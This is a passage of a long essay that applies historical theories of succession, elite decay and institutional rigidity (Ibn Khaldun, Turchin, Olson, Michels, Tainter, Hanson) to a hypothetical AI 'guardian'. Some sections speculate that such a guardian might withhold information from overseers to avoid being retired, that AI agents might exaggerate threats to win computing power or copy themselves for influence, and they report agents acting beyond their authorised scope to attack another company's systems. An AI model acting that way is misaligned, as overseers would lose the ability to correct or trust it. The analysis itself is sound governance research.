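Succession causes trouble well before the ruler dies. Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the certainty of a future succession crisis influences the whole period of a dictator's rule. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), a monarch's death in Europe often led to civil or international war, and the instability ended only when a new monarch was firmly on the throne.

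States had to survive many successions. Haywood found that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, which implies an average reign of about 14 years. The Tang dynasty's 289 years had room for 20 reigns of that length. The length of a reign didn't depend on the emperor's age when he took the throne, which suggests that old age ended relatively few reigns.

Roman emperors were in more danger from each other and from their own troops. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) analysed 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, 43 of whom died by murder, by suicide or in battle. The risk was highest just after an emperor took power, fell for 13 years, and then jumped. Relatively few emperors ruled for longer than that, so the jump is based on few deaths. Emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer than those who seized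 it or were appointed by the senate.

Adding the Byzantine emperors up to 1453 brings the total to 175 and lowers the share of violent deaths from 62% to 43%. The lower figure probably makes Byzantium look safer than it was, because plotters there often blinded an emperor or shut him in a monastery instead of killing him.

These figures give a rough upper limit on the chance that a succession would end the state. If rulers of the ancient empires reigned for 14 years on average, an empire that lasted 220 years went through about 15 reigns. Even if every empire had ended at a change of ruler, each change would have had only about a 1 in 15 chance of ending the empire. The true figure must be lower, since foreign armies destroyed many empires.

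### What a fixed rule achieved

Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 to test whether the rule for choosing an heir affected a ruler's risk of being deposed. Under election, the elite picked the next monarch, usually from one royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before any of his sons. Under primogeniture, it passed to his eldest son. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

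| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

An elected king had no crown prince to fear, but his supporters didn't know who would come next. Succession by seniority gave them a clear heir, but he was often nearly as old as the king and might never rule if he waited, whereas a young son had time to wait.

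Kokkonen and Sundell found that the risk of deposition was about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, even when they compared periods with different rules within the same state. They made this comparison because only kings who were already secure may have been able to impose primogeniture, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. In the first two or three centuries after 1000, states that used it lost more monarchs to foreign enemies than other states, and their internal stability seemed to make them stronger only later. Conquest ended just one of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout their existence (the Kingdom of Mallorca), but nine of the 11 that always used election or seniority. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, but a later book, described in Broadstreet's *How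 Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, also found that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions and longer dynasties.

Some institutions have coped well with frequent successions and no hereditary rule. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) gives a median time in office of 9 years for popes and 6 for the doges of Venice, compared with 24 to 27 years for other European rulers who reached the age of 40. Yet the Catholic Church and the Venetian Republic far outlasted most kingdoms. Their electors chose old men and stayed in place when the office changed hands, and in Venice a set of councils held most of the power. A guardian made of many AI systems might be safer if it worked like Venice, so that replacing any one system could not change everything.

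### When the successor wants something else

A regime can survive a succession and still abandon its purpose. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this the central point of his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Stalin and Mao both held power very securely until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the contest to succeed Stalin, kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By the 1980s the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His reforms went much further than the party could control, and the Soviet Union broke up six years after he took office. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976, returned most farming to private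 hands and moved towards a market economy.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for the old policies, not because the systems had stopped working. He says the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

The political scientist Joseph Torigian accepts that the successions after Stalin and Mao produced leaders more open to reform, but in *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) he disputes the usual account of why those leaders won. In *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (The Diplomat, 2022), he says that Khrushchev won because he had compromising material on rivals who had taken part in Stalin's crimes. Marshal Zhukov, who controlled the armed forces, used it against them in a showdown in 1957. If that is right, nobody chose Khrushchev for his policies, and the Soviet Union got them because he was better at fighting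 for the job. A guardian AI's mandate could also change without anyone choosing the change, if its makers picked each new version mainly for its abilities.

Caplan thinks the most important reason successors moved in the direction they did was probably that Soviet and Chinese officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its future leaders would never see a better alternative. In a post on Econlib (2005), he concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". This conclusion is uncomfortable for supporters of a guardian AI, who are trying to solve that problem. Whatever kept a guardian faithful to a good mandate through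 many replacements could also keep one faithful to a terrible mandate.

In their report for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues contrast Caplan's view with an estimate by Anders Sandberg, who researched how ageing affects political leaders while at Oxford. Sandberg modelled how a leader's age changes his risk of losing power, then removed that effect. He estimated that the average dictator, who held power for about 12 years, would have lasted only about four years longer, because most dictators are overthrown by people around them long before old age would have removed them.

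The disagreement is sharpest over Stalin. Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed both men. That would require about a 0.3% risk of losing power each year, which is lower than the ancient empires' risk of ending and far lower than the 8% or so that the average dictator faced. So 80% seems too high, although Stalin wasn't an average dictator, because he had killed most of his serious rivals. An average gain of four years could also mean that 99 dictators out of 100 gained nothing and one gained four centuries, and data on ordinary dictators could easily miss such a case.

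Sandberg's estimate of how long one person stays in power also doesn't address most of Caplan's argument, which is mainly about what happens to a regime's goals when a successor takes over. A guardian's makers should worry more about Caplan's question, since a system that doesn't age could still have many successors.

### Replacing one version with another

A guardian that does not age and has copies in many places could avoid successions caused by death, but AI companies currently replace their leading models within months. A new version would be a successor even if it kept the same name and written mandate. It might interpret the mandate differently, just as Peter III of Russia held the same office as Elizabeth and used it to help her enemy.

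A guardian AI would probably avoid some of the problems of human succession. A new version would have no reason to hasten the old one's death to gain more years in power, unless it had picked up ambitions its makers never intended. Its makers could also test it before handing over control, which nobody can do with a crown prince.

Governments and companies that expected a new version of the guardian next year would still behave like courtiers. They would try to influence how its makers trained the new version, and they might prepare in case it treated them worse. Whoever controlled the training could take over the guardian without defeating it. The night watchman would need the major powers' consent for any change to its duties, and those powers would have good reason to fight over every upgrade that might change how it carried them out.

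If a guardian is upgraded often, each upgrade also has to be very reliable. The table shows how reliable each one would have to be for the guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, assuming that every upgrade carries the same independent risk and nothing else can go wrong.

| Time between upgrades | Upgrades in 10,000 years | Highest acceptable chance of failure per upgrade |
|---|---|---|
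| 6 months | 20,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 100 years | 100 | 1 in 950 |

A guardian with a fifty-year term and two upgrades a year would need the same reliability as the one in the last row, because it would also go through 100 upgrades. If each upgrade carried a 1 in 15 risk, the upper limit for a succession in an ancient empire, a guardian upgraded twice a year would last less than eight years on average.

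Makers could avoid this risk if they stopped upgrading the guardian, but they would then face a dilemma much like the one Caplan describes for dictatorships. A guardian that never changed would keep its original interpretation of the mandate and gradually fall behind any AI systems it allowed others to improve. One that kept up would go through a succession with every upgrade. The guardian could avoid the dilemma by banning AI progress everywhere else, but that would defeat one aim of the night-watchman proposal.

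Primogeniture, as practised in European monarchies, suggests a partial remedy. It worked because everyone knew the rule in advance and there was usually only one candidate. Founders could similarly decide in advance when to upgrade the AI and what tests a new version must pass, while nobody yet knows which version, or whose interests, the rule would favour. They would have to accept that the rule might sometimes reject the most capable candidate. Such a rule would reduce fighting over the succession, but it would not ensure that a new version kept the old one's goals, just as primogeniture never guaranteed that a son would share his father's aims. Keeping the goals the same is a separate problem, which involves checking and resetting them.

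### Soldiers and officials who might defect

A ruler can't govern a large state alone, so he has to give other people soldiers, money and authority, which they can use against him. Catherine the Great needed the guards regiments to depose Peter III, and Khrushchev needed Zhukov against his rivals. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that sharing power and controlling the population are the two problems that shape every dictatorship.

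His data suggest that sharing power is the more dangerous of the two for the dictator. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, Svolik found that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite were behind more than two thirds of those exits. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a similar figure from another data set, in which coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders who left office irregularly.

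Rulers have often dealt with this by relying on family. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that rulers of 27 European monarchies were less likely to lose their thrones if they had more living relatives. Female relatives reduced the risk of being overthrown by outsiders and by other family members. Male relatives helped mainly against outsiders, probably because a brother or an uncle could also want the throne.

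AI staff might be much more loyal than any relative. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if aligned AI systems did all of an institution's critical work, its essential supporters would no longer start rebellions or allow them. Most human officials also care about their own survival and status, while designers could in principle build an AI system to pursue only the goal it was given.

This argument is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the AI staff being aligned. Staff who want exactly what the institution wants won't betray it, whether they are machines or people. Designers would have to be able to build such systems and recognise when they have failed, and recent experience is not encouraging. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents built by OpenAI had acted together outside their authorised scope the month before and attacked another company's systems, although they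 were supposed to be isolated from one another. Those agents weren't the thoroughly tested staff that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind, so the incident doesn't refute their argument, but it shows that replacing human staff with AI doesn't by itself prevent a conspiracy.

AI staff might be able to act together more easily than people. A human plotter has to find out which colleagues would join him, and any of them might report him. Suppose a ruler has 100 guards, and each independently has a 1% chance of turning against him. The chance that most of them do so at once is practically zero. If the guards are instead 100 copies of one AI system, and that system has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would make it turn, there is a 1% chance that all 100 turn together. Human guards influence one another, so the real difference is smaller, but copies of one system have much more in common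 than the members of any army.

A guardian's makers could use several different AI systems, so that one flaw would be less likely to affect them all. But different systems would also be more likely to disagree about what the mandate required, which would raise the risk of the guardian splitting into rival factions. The makers would have to weigh these risks without a human precedent, because no human institution has staff who are nearly copies of one another.

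Disloyal staff have also sometimes saved people from their rulers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to reverse his reforms. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a guardian began to misuse its power, staff loyal to the guardian itself would still carry out its orders. Its makers would need staff loyal to the mandate who could refuse orders that violated it, even though this would make the guardian easier to overthrow.

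## Decay through elites and interest groups

Four well-known theories describe how the people who benefit most from a government or organisation gradually weaken it. A coup, by contrast, can bring down a government that was working well a week earlier. Most of the theories depend on human concerns such as children, careers and status, so a guardian AI might escape some of this decay.

### Solidarity and luxury

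In *The Muqaddimah* (1377), the North African historian Ibn Khaldun explained why dynasties decay. He began with group feeling, the loyalty that makes members of a tribe willing to fight and die for one another. Desert tribes have the most of it, he thought, because their lives are hard and they share whatever glory they win. It lets them defeat richer but less united people and found a dynasty.

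Victory then destroys the group feeling. The leader stops sharing power with his companions, so they have less reason to risk their lives for him. The companions' children serve for pay, which few people will die for. Comfort also makes each generation softer and more expensive to support. The ruler has to raise his supporters' allowances, but his tax revenue hardly grows, so he can afford fewer soldiers. On a fixed budget, four increases of a quarter each in a soldier's allowance would shrink the army by 59%. Eventually a neighbour or a subject tribe attacks, and the dynasty can't defend itself.

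Ibn Khaldun thought this usually took three generations of 40 years, or 120 years. The founders are tough, their children remember them and keep some of their qualities, and their grandchildren have to rely on others for protection. He allowed for exceptions. A large dynasty lasts longer because its provinces break away one at a time. A ruler can gain time by recruiting tough outsiders, as the sultans of Egypt did with enslaved soldiers called Mamluks. And a feeble dynasty can survive if nobody happens to attack it.

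Ibn Khaldun supported the 40 years with the story of the Israelites' time in the desert and compared the 120 years to the natural human lifespan according to astrologers, rather than deriving either figure from a count of dynasties. Arbesman's ancient empires lasted nearly twice the 120 years on average. The Almoravids, a Berber dynasty from the Sahara, fit the theory well, with about a century in power. The Ottomans ruled for about six centuries, but they recruited many of their best soldiers from outside, so Ibn Khaldun could have called them an exception. The theory allows so many exceptions that it is hard to refute.

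Saudi Arabia may be a current test of Ibn Khaldun's model. In *Does History Cycle?*, Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, calls it the present-day society closest to that model. Ibn Saud founded the kingdom in 1932, so it will be 120 years old in 2052.

### Too many people for the top posts

Turchin is the best-known supporter of structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first developed. In the Overcoming Bias post *Cycles of War & Empire*, Robin Hanson calls Turchin's main story a modest variation on earlier ones by Goldstone and Ibn Khaldun. Turchin's account relies less on the character of each generation and more on things researchers can try to measure, such as wages, taxes and the number of people competing for high office.

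Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, divide a typical cycle into five stages:

1. The state has enough money, most people live fairly well, and the population grows.
2. Economic growth slows while the population continues to rise. Wages fall, and landowners and employers get rich from cheap labour.
3. More wealthy people want high office, but the number of posts hardly changes. Turchin calls this elite overproduction.
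4. Rich families secure low taxes and hereditary privileges, which leaves the state short of money.
5. A riot, a famine or an assassination sets off a rebellion or civil war.

Even slow growth in the number of candidates can create a severe shortage of posts. If the number of posts stays fixed and the number of candidates grows by 1% a year, the number of candidates per post doubles after 70 years and quadruples after 140. At 3% a year, it doubles after 23 years and quadruples after 47. Turchin uses the same reasoning to explain why cycles took two or three centuries in Christian societies but a century or less in Islamic ones, where powerful men could have several wives and more sons. A cycle of two or three centuries would fit the finding that a state's risk of ending rises for its first two centuries.

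Recovery can be slow too. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of *Secular Cycles*, by Turchin and Sergey Nefedov, describes a depression after the breakdown that can last 100 to 150 years. The peasants have enough land by then, but wars keep them from farming much of it until the nobility has shrunk.

Researchers combine measures of poverty, elite competition and the state's money troubles into a Political Stress Indicator. Turchin usually multiplies the three, so a shortage of elite posts adds little stress if most people are well off and the state has plenty of money. The theory predicts that serious unrest becomes more likely as the indicator rises, but not what form the unrest will take or how bad it will be.

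Those outcomes seem very hard to predict. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) compared 168 crises from prehistoric to industrial times. They found that consequences such as wars and epidemics were uncorrelated with one another, and concluded that there was no typical crisis. This is compatible with structural-demographic theory, but it limits how useful the theory's warnings would be, because the same warning could come before a minor palace coup or the collapse of the whole state. A collection of crises also can't show how often societies under similar pressure avoided one.

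Evidence that rising pressure leads to unrest comes from other studies. In *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, Turchin lists research that applied the theory to about 20 past societies, and a 2010 forecast that the United States would become unstable around 2020. The 20 or so past cases are less convincing than they sound, because the researchers already knew when the unrest had happened and could choose where each cycle began and ended. They also measured poverty differently in different places, using wages in the modern United States and access to farmland elsewhere. The 2010 forecast was made before the unrest, but it is only one success, and a pandemic that the theory hadn't predicted also struck in 2020. Georg Orlandi and Turchin have published forecasts for Japan up to 2050, which they plan to check after ten years.

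Governments can sometimes relieve the pressure. *Crises Averted* describes four societies that reformed before unrest led to a major breakdown: early republican Rome, nineteenth-century England and Russia, and the United States around 1900. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, notes in its summary of the study that such solutions were rarely perfect or permanent. In Russia, for example, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, but revolution ended the monarchy 56 years later.

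### Lobbies in peaceful countries

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long periods of stability also do damage. Suppose a tariff gives 100 firms an extra $1 million each and costs 100 million shoppers $2 each. The country loses $100 million overall, but each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any shopper would campaign over $2. According to Econlib, many of the lobbies Olson studied wanted limits on competition that would cost everyone else more than the lobby gained.

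Lobbies take time to organise and rarely disband, so a stable country accumulates them. They delay political decisions and protect old industries against new ones, and the economy grows more slowly as the decades pass. Olson thought a lost war or a revolution could remove the lobbies, and he used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after 1945.

Countries recovering from a war often grow quickly anyway, because they are rebuilding. A study by Peter Murrell avoided this problem by comparing industries within the same country. If lobbies were holding Britain back, its new industries should have done much better than its old ones, because lobbies had had less time to form in them. The gap should have been smaller in West Germany. Greenspun (2009), in *how rich countries die*, reports that Murrell found this pattern.

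Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, found support for Olson among the rich countries of the OECD after controlling for several other factors. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 tests and judged the theory fairly well supported overall. Most studies have found slower growth in countries with a longer history of political stability. But most studies that counted interest groups found little or no link between the number of groups and growth. Stability may therefore slow growth for some other reason, or the number of groups may be a poor measure of their power.

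*The Rise and Decline of Nations* also suited its time. *Power, prosperity and social choice*, a review article, notes that Olson's ideas seemed to fit the relative decline of Britain and the United States in the 1970s. In the 1990s, however, the American economy grew faster than Germany's or Japan's, although no war or revolution had destroyed America's lobbies.

### Leaders who become hard to replace

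Robert Michels, a German sociologist, thought that a few people end up controlling even organisations devoted to equality. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members. He belonged to it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, starts from the claim that "Democracy is inconceivable without organization". Workers need to organise to get anything done, but a million people can't run a party in mass meetings, so they hand the work to officials. The officials gain experience, control the party's money and newspapers, and soon know far more than the members who are supposed to supervise them. Many are former workers who now have a better income and a higher position than before. They become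 cautious about anything that might endanger the party or their jobs. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. He set no timetable, but the party he studied had been united for less than 40 years when he published the book.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's law on 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. They used each wiki's internal records to follow it as it became large and complex. The results supported Michels's prediction that a small group of early members would consolidate their power as their interests diverged from other members'. This is a demanding test, because volunteers earn no salary and can leave easily.

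*The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) reports more mixed results for Wikipedia, the largest wiki. The early features of its system of norms persisted over 15 years, and some became stronger, as Michels would have expected. But the results also fit other research that found Wikipedia's governance gradually becoming less centralised.

"Iron law" is probably too strong. Jacobin accepts only that large parties tend to come under the control of their professional staff. The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union. For much of the twentieth century it had two internal parties, and its members regularly voted their leaders out.

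### A guardian without heirs or a salary

A guardian that was a single AI system would lack most of the motives in these theories.

| Theory | What causes the decay | Usual time | Would it affect a single guardian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibn Khaldun | Heirs grow up in comfort, and the leader stops sharing power | About 120 years | Mostly no |
| Structural-demographic theory | Falling wages, too few high posts, a state short of money | 200 to 300 years | Only through the people it guards |
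| Olson | Small groups seek private gains | Decades | Only through people who influence it |
| Michels | Officials know more than members and protect their positions | Decades | Possibly |

Such a guardian would have no heirs to spoil, no career to protect and no growing warrior class like the one that splits states in Bennett's simulation.

Michels's theory is harder to dismiss. The wikis suggest that leaders can entrench themselves without being paid, and a superintelligence would be even harder to supervise than a party official because it would know far more than its human overseers. A guardian that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophes might also conclude that it had to stay in charge to do so, and withhold information from overseers who were thinking of retiring it. The major powers could retire the night watchman, but they would depend largely on it for information about whether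 it was doing its job.

Part of Ibn Khaldun's theory might also apply. He thought that people stop making an effort once they have won power, so they no longer practise the skills that won it. A guardian that had prevented every serious attack for a century would have no recent experience of fighting one off. It could run exercises, but somebody would have to make them as hard as a real attack. As in Tokugawa Japan, any weakness might do little harm until a real threat appeared.

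### Many agents and a limited supply of computing power

Some of the missing motives could return if the guardian consisted of many AI agents. Suppose one agent watches for engineered pathogens and another for cyberattacks, and both need computing power from the same limited supply. If each cares only about preventing its own kind of disaster, each has a reason to exaggerate that danger to get a larger share, even if neither is selfish. Government departments with separate budgets behave similarly. The agents could avoid this if they all cared about the total risk, but that would be harder to arrange if their makers had built them differently to avoid shared flaws.

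Elite overproduction could happen quickly among agents. Human elites take decades to double in number, while a program can copy itself in minutes. If influence within the guardian depended on how many copies an agent had, each agent would have a reason to make more. The makers could fix the number of copies from the start, which no king could do with his nobles, but they would also have to prevent the agents from changing that limit later.

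The agents that allocated computing power might become like Michels's party officials. They would know more than the others about what the whole system was doing, and agents that depended on them for resources might hesitate to report the allocators' mistakes. One remedy, based on the printers' union, is to have two groups of agents compete for the job. But organised opposition inside a guardian could make it more likely to split into warring factions. The wikis are the closest evidence on how such a system might develop, but human volunteers may be a poor guide to AI agents.

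### Human elites under a guardian

Even a perfectly stable guardian would have to deal with human elites and lobbies, unless it took over human politics. It might make everyone rich, but it couldn't give everyone a high position, because people value such positions partly because they are scarce. Turchin estimates political stress by multiplying poverty by elite competition. If he is right, ending poverty would keep stress low however fierce the competition became, but if the two should be added, competition alone could cause serious unrest. The guardian could stop any resulting civil wars, but ambitious people who couldn't take power from each other by force would have more reason to try to influence the guardian.

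Olson's reasoning applies especially well to catastrophes, because everyone shares the risk. For example, a biotechnology company might want an exemption from the guardian's inspections. The exemption would earn the company $10 billion a year but add a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that killed everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 80,000 deaths a year, but each person's risk would rise by so little that few would campaign against it. A guardian that ignored all lobbying would refuse the exemption, but one whose duties depended on human governments might have to accept it if lobbyists had persuaded enough of them.

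The night watchman's duties could change only by consensus among the major powers, so exemptions would be hard to add but also hard to remove. If there were five powers, and a lobby had an independent 20% chance of persuading each one to block a reform, it would have a 67% chance of stopping the reform. Over time, the mandate could accumulate exemptions that almost everyone regretted.

Wars and revolutions sometimes cleared away such arrangements, but they also caused terrible suffering. A successful guardian would prevent many of these, so lobbies might have longer to accumulate than in any previous society. Its founders could make every exemption expire after ten years unless all five powers agreed to renew it. A lobby would then have to persuade all five instead of one. If it had the same 20% chance with each, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts.

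## Decay through complexity and rigidity

Even a guardian that no lobby could influence would have to add safeguards as new technologies appeared. Each safeguard might be a sensible response to a real danger, yet together they could make the guardian expensive to run and hard to change. Several theories describe this kind of decay, and none depends on greed or aging.

### Diminishing returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter set out the best-known theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and layers of administration. People start with the solutions that take the fewest resources and work best, so later additions tend to take more and achieve less. Eventually a society may use almost all its spare resources to keep things as they are. An invasion or a run of bad harvests can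 then leave people giving the central government more than they get from it, so that they are better off letting it collapse.

C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian, blamed the growth of bureaucracy on officials' self-interest. The number of officials and clerks at the British Admiralty rose from 4,366 in 1914 to 33,574 in 1967, while the navy shrank from 542 ships to 114. Tainter calls Parkinson's explanation too simple, because private industry in several countries also came to employ more administrators per production worker, even though a firm that hired useless ones would lose money. He thinks complex organisations need administrators to process information and coordinate their parts. If he is right, an organisation of perfectly honest AI systems would have the same problem of growing administration.

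Some of Tainter's evidence is weaker than it looks. Between 1930 and 1982, US health care spending rose from 3.3% to 10.5% of national income, and life expectancy rose from 59.7 to 74.5 years. Tainter divides life expectancy by the share of income spent and concludes that productivity fell by over 57%. But this credits the health system of 1930 with all 59.7 years, most of which people would have lived without it. Even if returns fell, almost 15 more years of life may well be worth another 7% of national income.

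Rome is Tainter's main historical example. Its early conquests paid for themselves, and after Rome seized Macedonia's treasury in 167 BCE, it stopped collecting a direct tax from its citizens. Once it had conquered its richest neighbours, it had to support its army and officials mainly by taxing farmers. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in coins. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus, but by the late 260s CE its replacement contained less than 5% silver. Diocletian, who took power in 284, restored order by enlarging the army and roughly doubling the number of provinces, each with its own officials. High taxes drove some farmers off their land, which left fewer people to pay the taxes. When the western empire fell in the fifth century, many of its subjects did little to save it, and the kingdoms that followed were cheaper to run.

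Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, uses Rome again to argue that complexity usually grows in response to problems and forces a society to consume more. But the eastern half of the empire had gone through the same reforms and survived. After losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, it simplified its government and carried on. In later work, Tainter accepts simplification as a possible outcome, along with collapse and finding more energy. This makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain a state's survival as easily as its fall.

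The anthropologist Edmund Leach questioned Tainter's choice of examples and wrote, in the London Review of Books' *Sudden losses of complexity*, that Tainter seemed to know very little about the Asian and Mediterranean sites he used for comparison. A later book by Guy Middleton opposes simple explanations of collapse, and Anderson (2020), in *Complexities of Collapse*, suggests it should have been titled "NOT Understanding Collapse". Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, modelled Rome's history using the size of its army and the debasement of its coins. They argue that preventing decline required strong central control, so at least some of Rome's administration may have been worth its cost.

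A guardian would probably face diminishing returns too. Suppose each layer of inspection takes the same resources and catches half of the attacks that earlier layers missed. The first layer stops 50% of attacks and the tenth stops about 0.1%. When one attack could kill everyone, the tenth may still be worth adding, so a guardian might keep adding layers long after an ordinary government would stop. Tainter (1996) concludes in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that systems of this kind must eventually either use more and more energy or collapse. A guardian could perhaps build enough power stations to put that off for centuries.

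A guardian AI's subjects couldn't abandon it as Rome's subjects abandoned the empire, because its own AI systems would do its work. If it needed more and more resources to keep running, it would therefore be more likely to burden the people it protected, or to have nothing to spare in an emergency, than to collapse.

### Rules made for an earlier world

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that political decay begins when a society changes faster than its institutions can. Unlike Tainter, he thought complexity made an institution stronger, because one with many parts and purposes could lose some of them and survive. He also considered an organisation more adaptable if it had outlived its original purpose and found another. By that standard, a guardian AI that stopped preventing catastrophes and took up another purpose would count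 as a success.

Francis Fukuyama, in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), describes institutions decaying through rigidity as well as capture by elites. People become attached to their institutions' rules and keep following them after conditions change. One of his examples is the United States Forest Service, which made fighting fires a central task after a disastrous fire in 1910. Many western forests need small fires to clear undergrowth, so decades of putting them out left more fuel for large ones. Some foresters and landowners argued for deliberate burning as early as the 1910s, but the service didn't abandon its policy of putting out every fire until the 1970s.

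A superintelligence would probably notice such a mistake sooner than the Forest Service did. The night watchman might still be unable to correct it if the major powers disagreed about changing its duties.

### Hanson's argument that a world government would rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson applies the idea of decay to world government. He says a system rots when it becomes steadily harder to change in useful ways. He knows this best from software, having worked as a software engineer for nine years. Programmers usually build a large program from separate modules so that they can change one without touching the others. But adapting the program to new hardware or new customers often requires matching changes in several modules, which then have to keep matching. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson says the same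 happens to an organisation's rules, such as those on salaries and travel expenses.

A simple model shows how quickly the cost of change can grow. Suppose changing one part forces changes to R other parts on average, and each of those forces changes to another R. The total number of changes is then

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5, each planned change leads to two changes in total. At 0.9 it leads to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. At R = 1 the average has no limit, so a large system might seem manageable for years and then become almost impossible to change after a few more connections.

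Programmers can simplify a program by reorganising it, which they call refactoring. Hanson says that this helps for a while but works less well each time, and that people eventually throw away almost every large program and write a new one. Similarly, younger competitors displace rigid firms, and other states displace rigid empires. A world government would have no outside rivals to replace it, so its agencies could refuse disruptive changes indefinitely. Hanson presents this as a risk to investigate. In *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw* he goes further and says that the only force against decay we have ever seen is Darwinian evolution, in which new versions replace more decayed ones.

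Without competition, decay can also be hard to detect. On the podcast, Hanson mentions the CDC, the American public health agency, which had gone a long time without handling a pandemic like the one in 2020. Even when one came, he and Callard found it hard to judge how well the agency was doing, because they had nothing to compare it with. A guardian might be even harder to judge. If someone attempted a catastrophic attack every 50 years, and the guardian's chance of stopping each one had fallen from 99.9% to 90%, the first successful attack would still take 500 years on average to arrive, and it might end civilisation.

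### Do the examples support him?

Hanson's evidence from firms is weak. He cites Daepp and colleagues, who found that a company's risk of death hardly depends on its age, and another study that found older firms grow more slowly. From this he concludes that firms rot. But a company that has already reached most of its possible customers would also grow slowly, even if it were as well run as ever. Hanson himself associates a constant chance of death with systems that don't decay in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*. Firms may still be decaying if something else, such as greater size or savings, protects the older ones, but the flat death rate isn't evidence of decay.

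Evidence from software supports Hanson's explanation better. In *Does Code Decay?* (2001), Stephen Eick and colleagues examined 15 years of changes to the software for a large telephone-switching system. Over that time, programmers had to alter more files to make a single change, as his explanation predicts. In *Software Aging* (1994), David Parnas wrote that programs age because their owners fail to update them as needs change, or because people who don't understand the original design change them badly. Even a program that nobody touches can stop working when the hardware changes. Some Windows programs that had run well on machines with one processor core broke on machines with several.

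In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson quotes counterexamples from Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for one type of personal computer, and programmers have since adapted it to run Android phones and much of the internet. Lemire accepts that hurried programmers create technical debt, meaning flawed and poorly documented code that nobody fixes because it works. But he thinks programmers have learned to cope with very large systems, and that they often start again because writing new code is more fun than reading old code.

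Hanson replies that Linux has kept its architecture, the part that is hard to change without changing everything else, and has grown by adding content to it. The distinction is useful, but it could explain away any exception, since one can always say that a program lasted because its architecture suited its task. The claim would be easier to test if someone predicted which architectures would last.

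The history of law partly contradicts the idea that replacement has to come from outside. Hanson describes the Roman emperor Justinian's legal reform as a kind of refactoring. By Justinian's own account, his commission in the 530s reduced three million lines of legal writing to 150,000. The existing state did this itself, and Napoleon's lawyers were still borrowing from the result more than 1,200 years later. English common law has grown for over 800 years without a complete rewrite. It has become too complicated for most people to use without a lawyer, but it can still change.

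Hanson also argues that industries innovate less when a few firms dominate them. The titles of the two studies he cites refer to an inverted U, the theory that innovation is greatest at a moderate level of competition. This theory supports his worry about a world government with no competitors, but it also suggests that too much competition can reduce innovation. His evidence from empires includes the disputed finding by Scheffer and colleagues that states age, but this aging could have causes other than rigidity.

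### Databases that lose their funding

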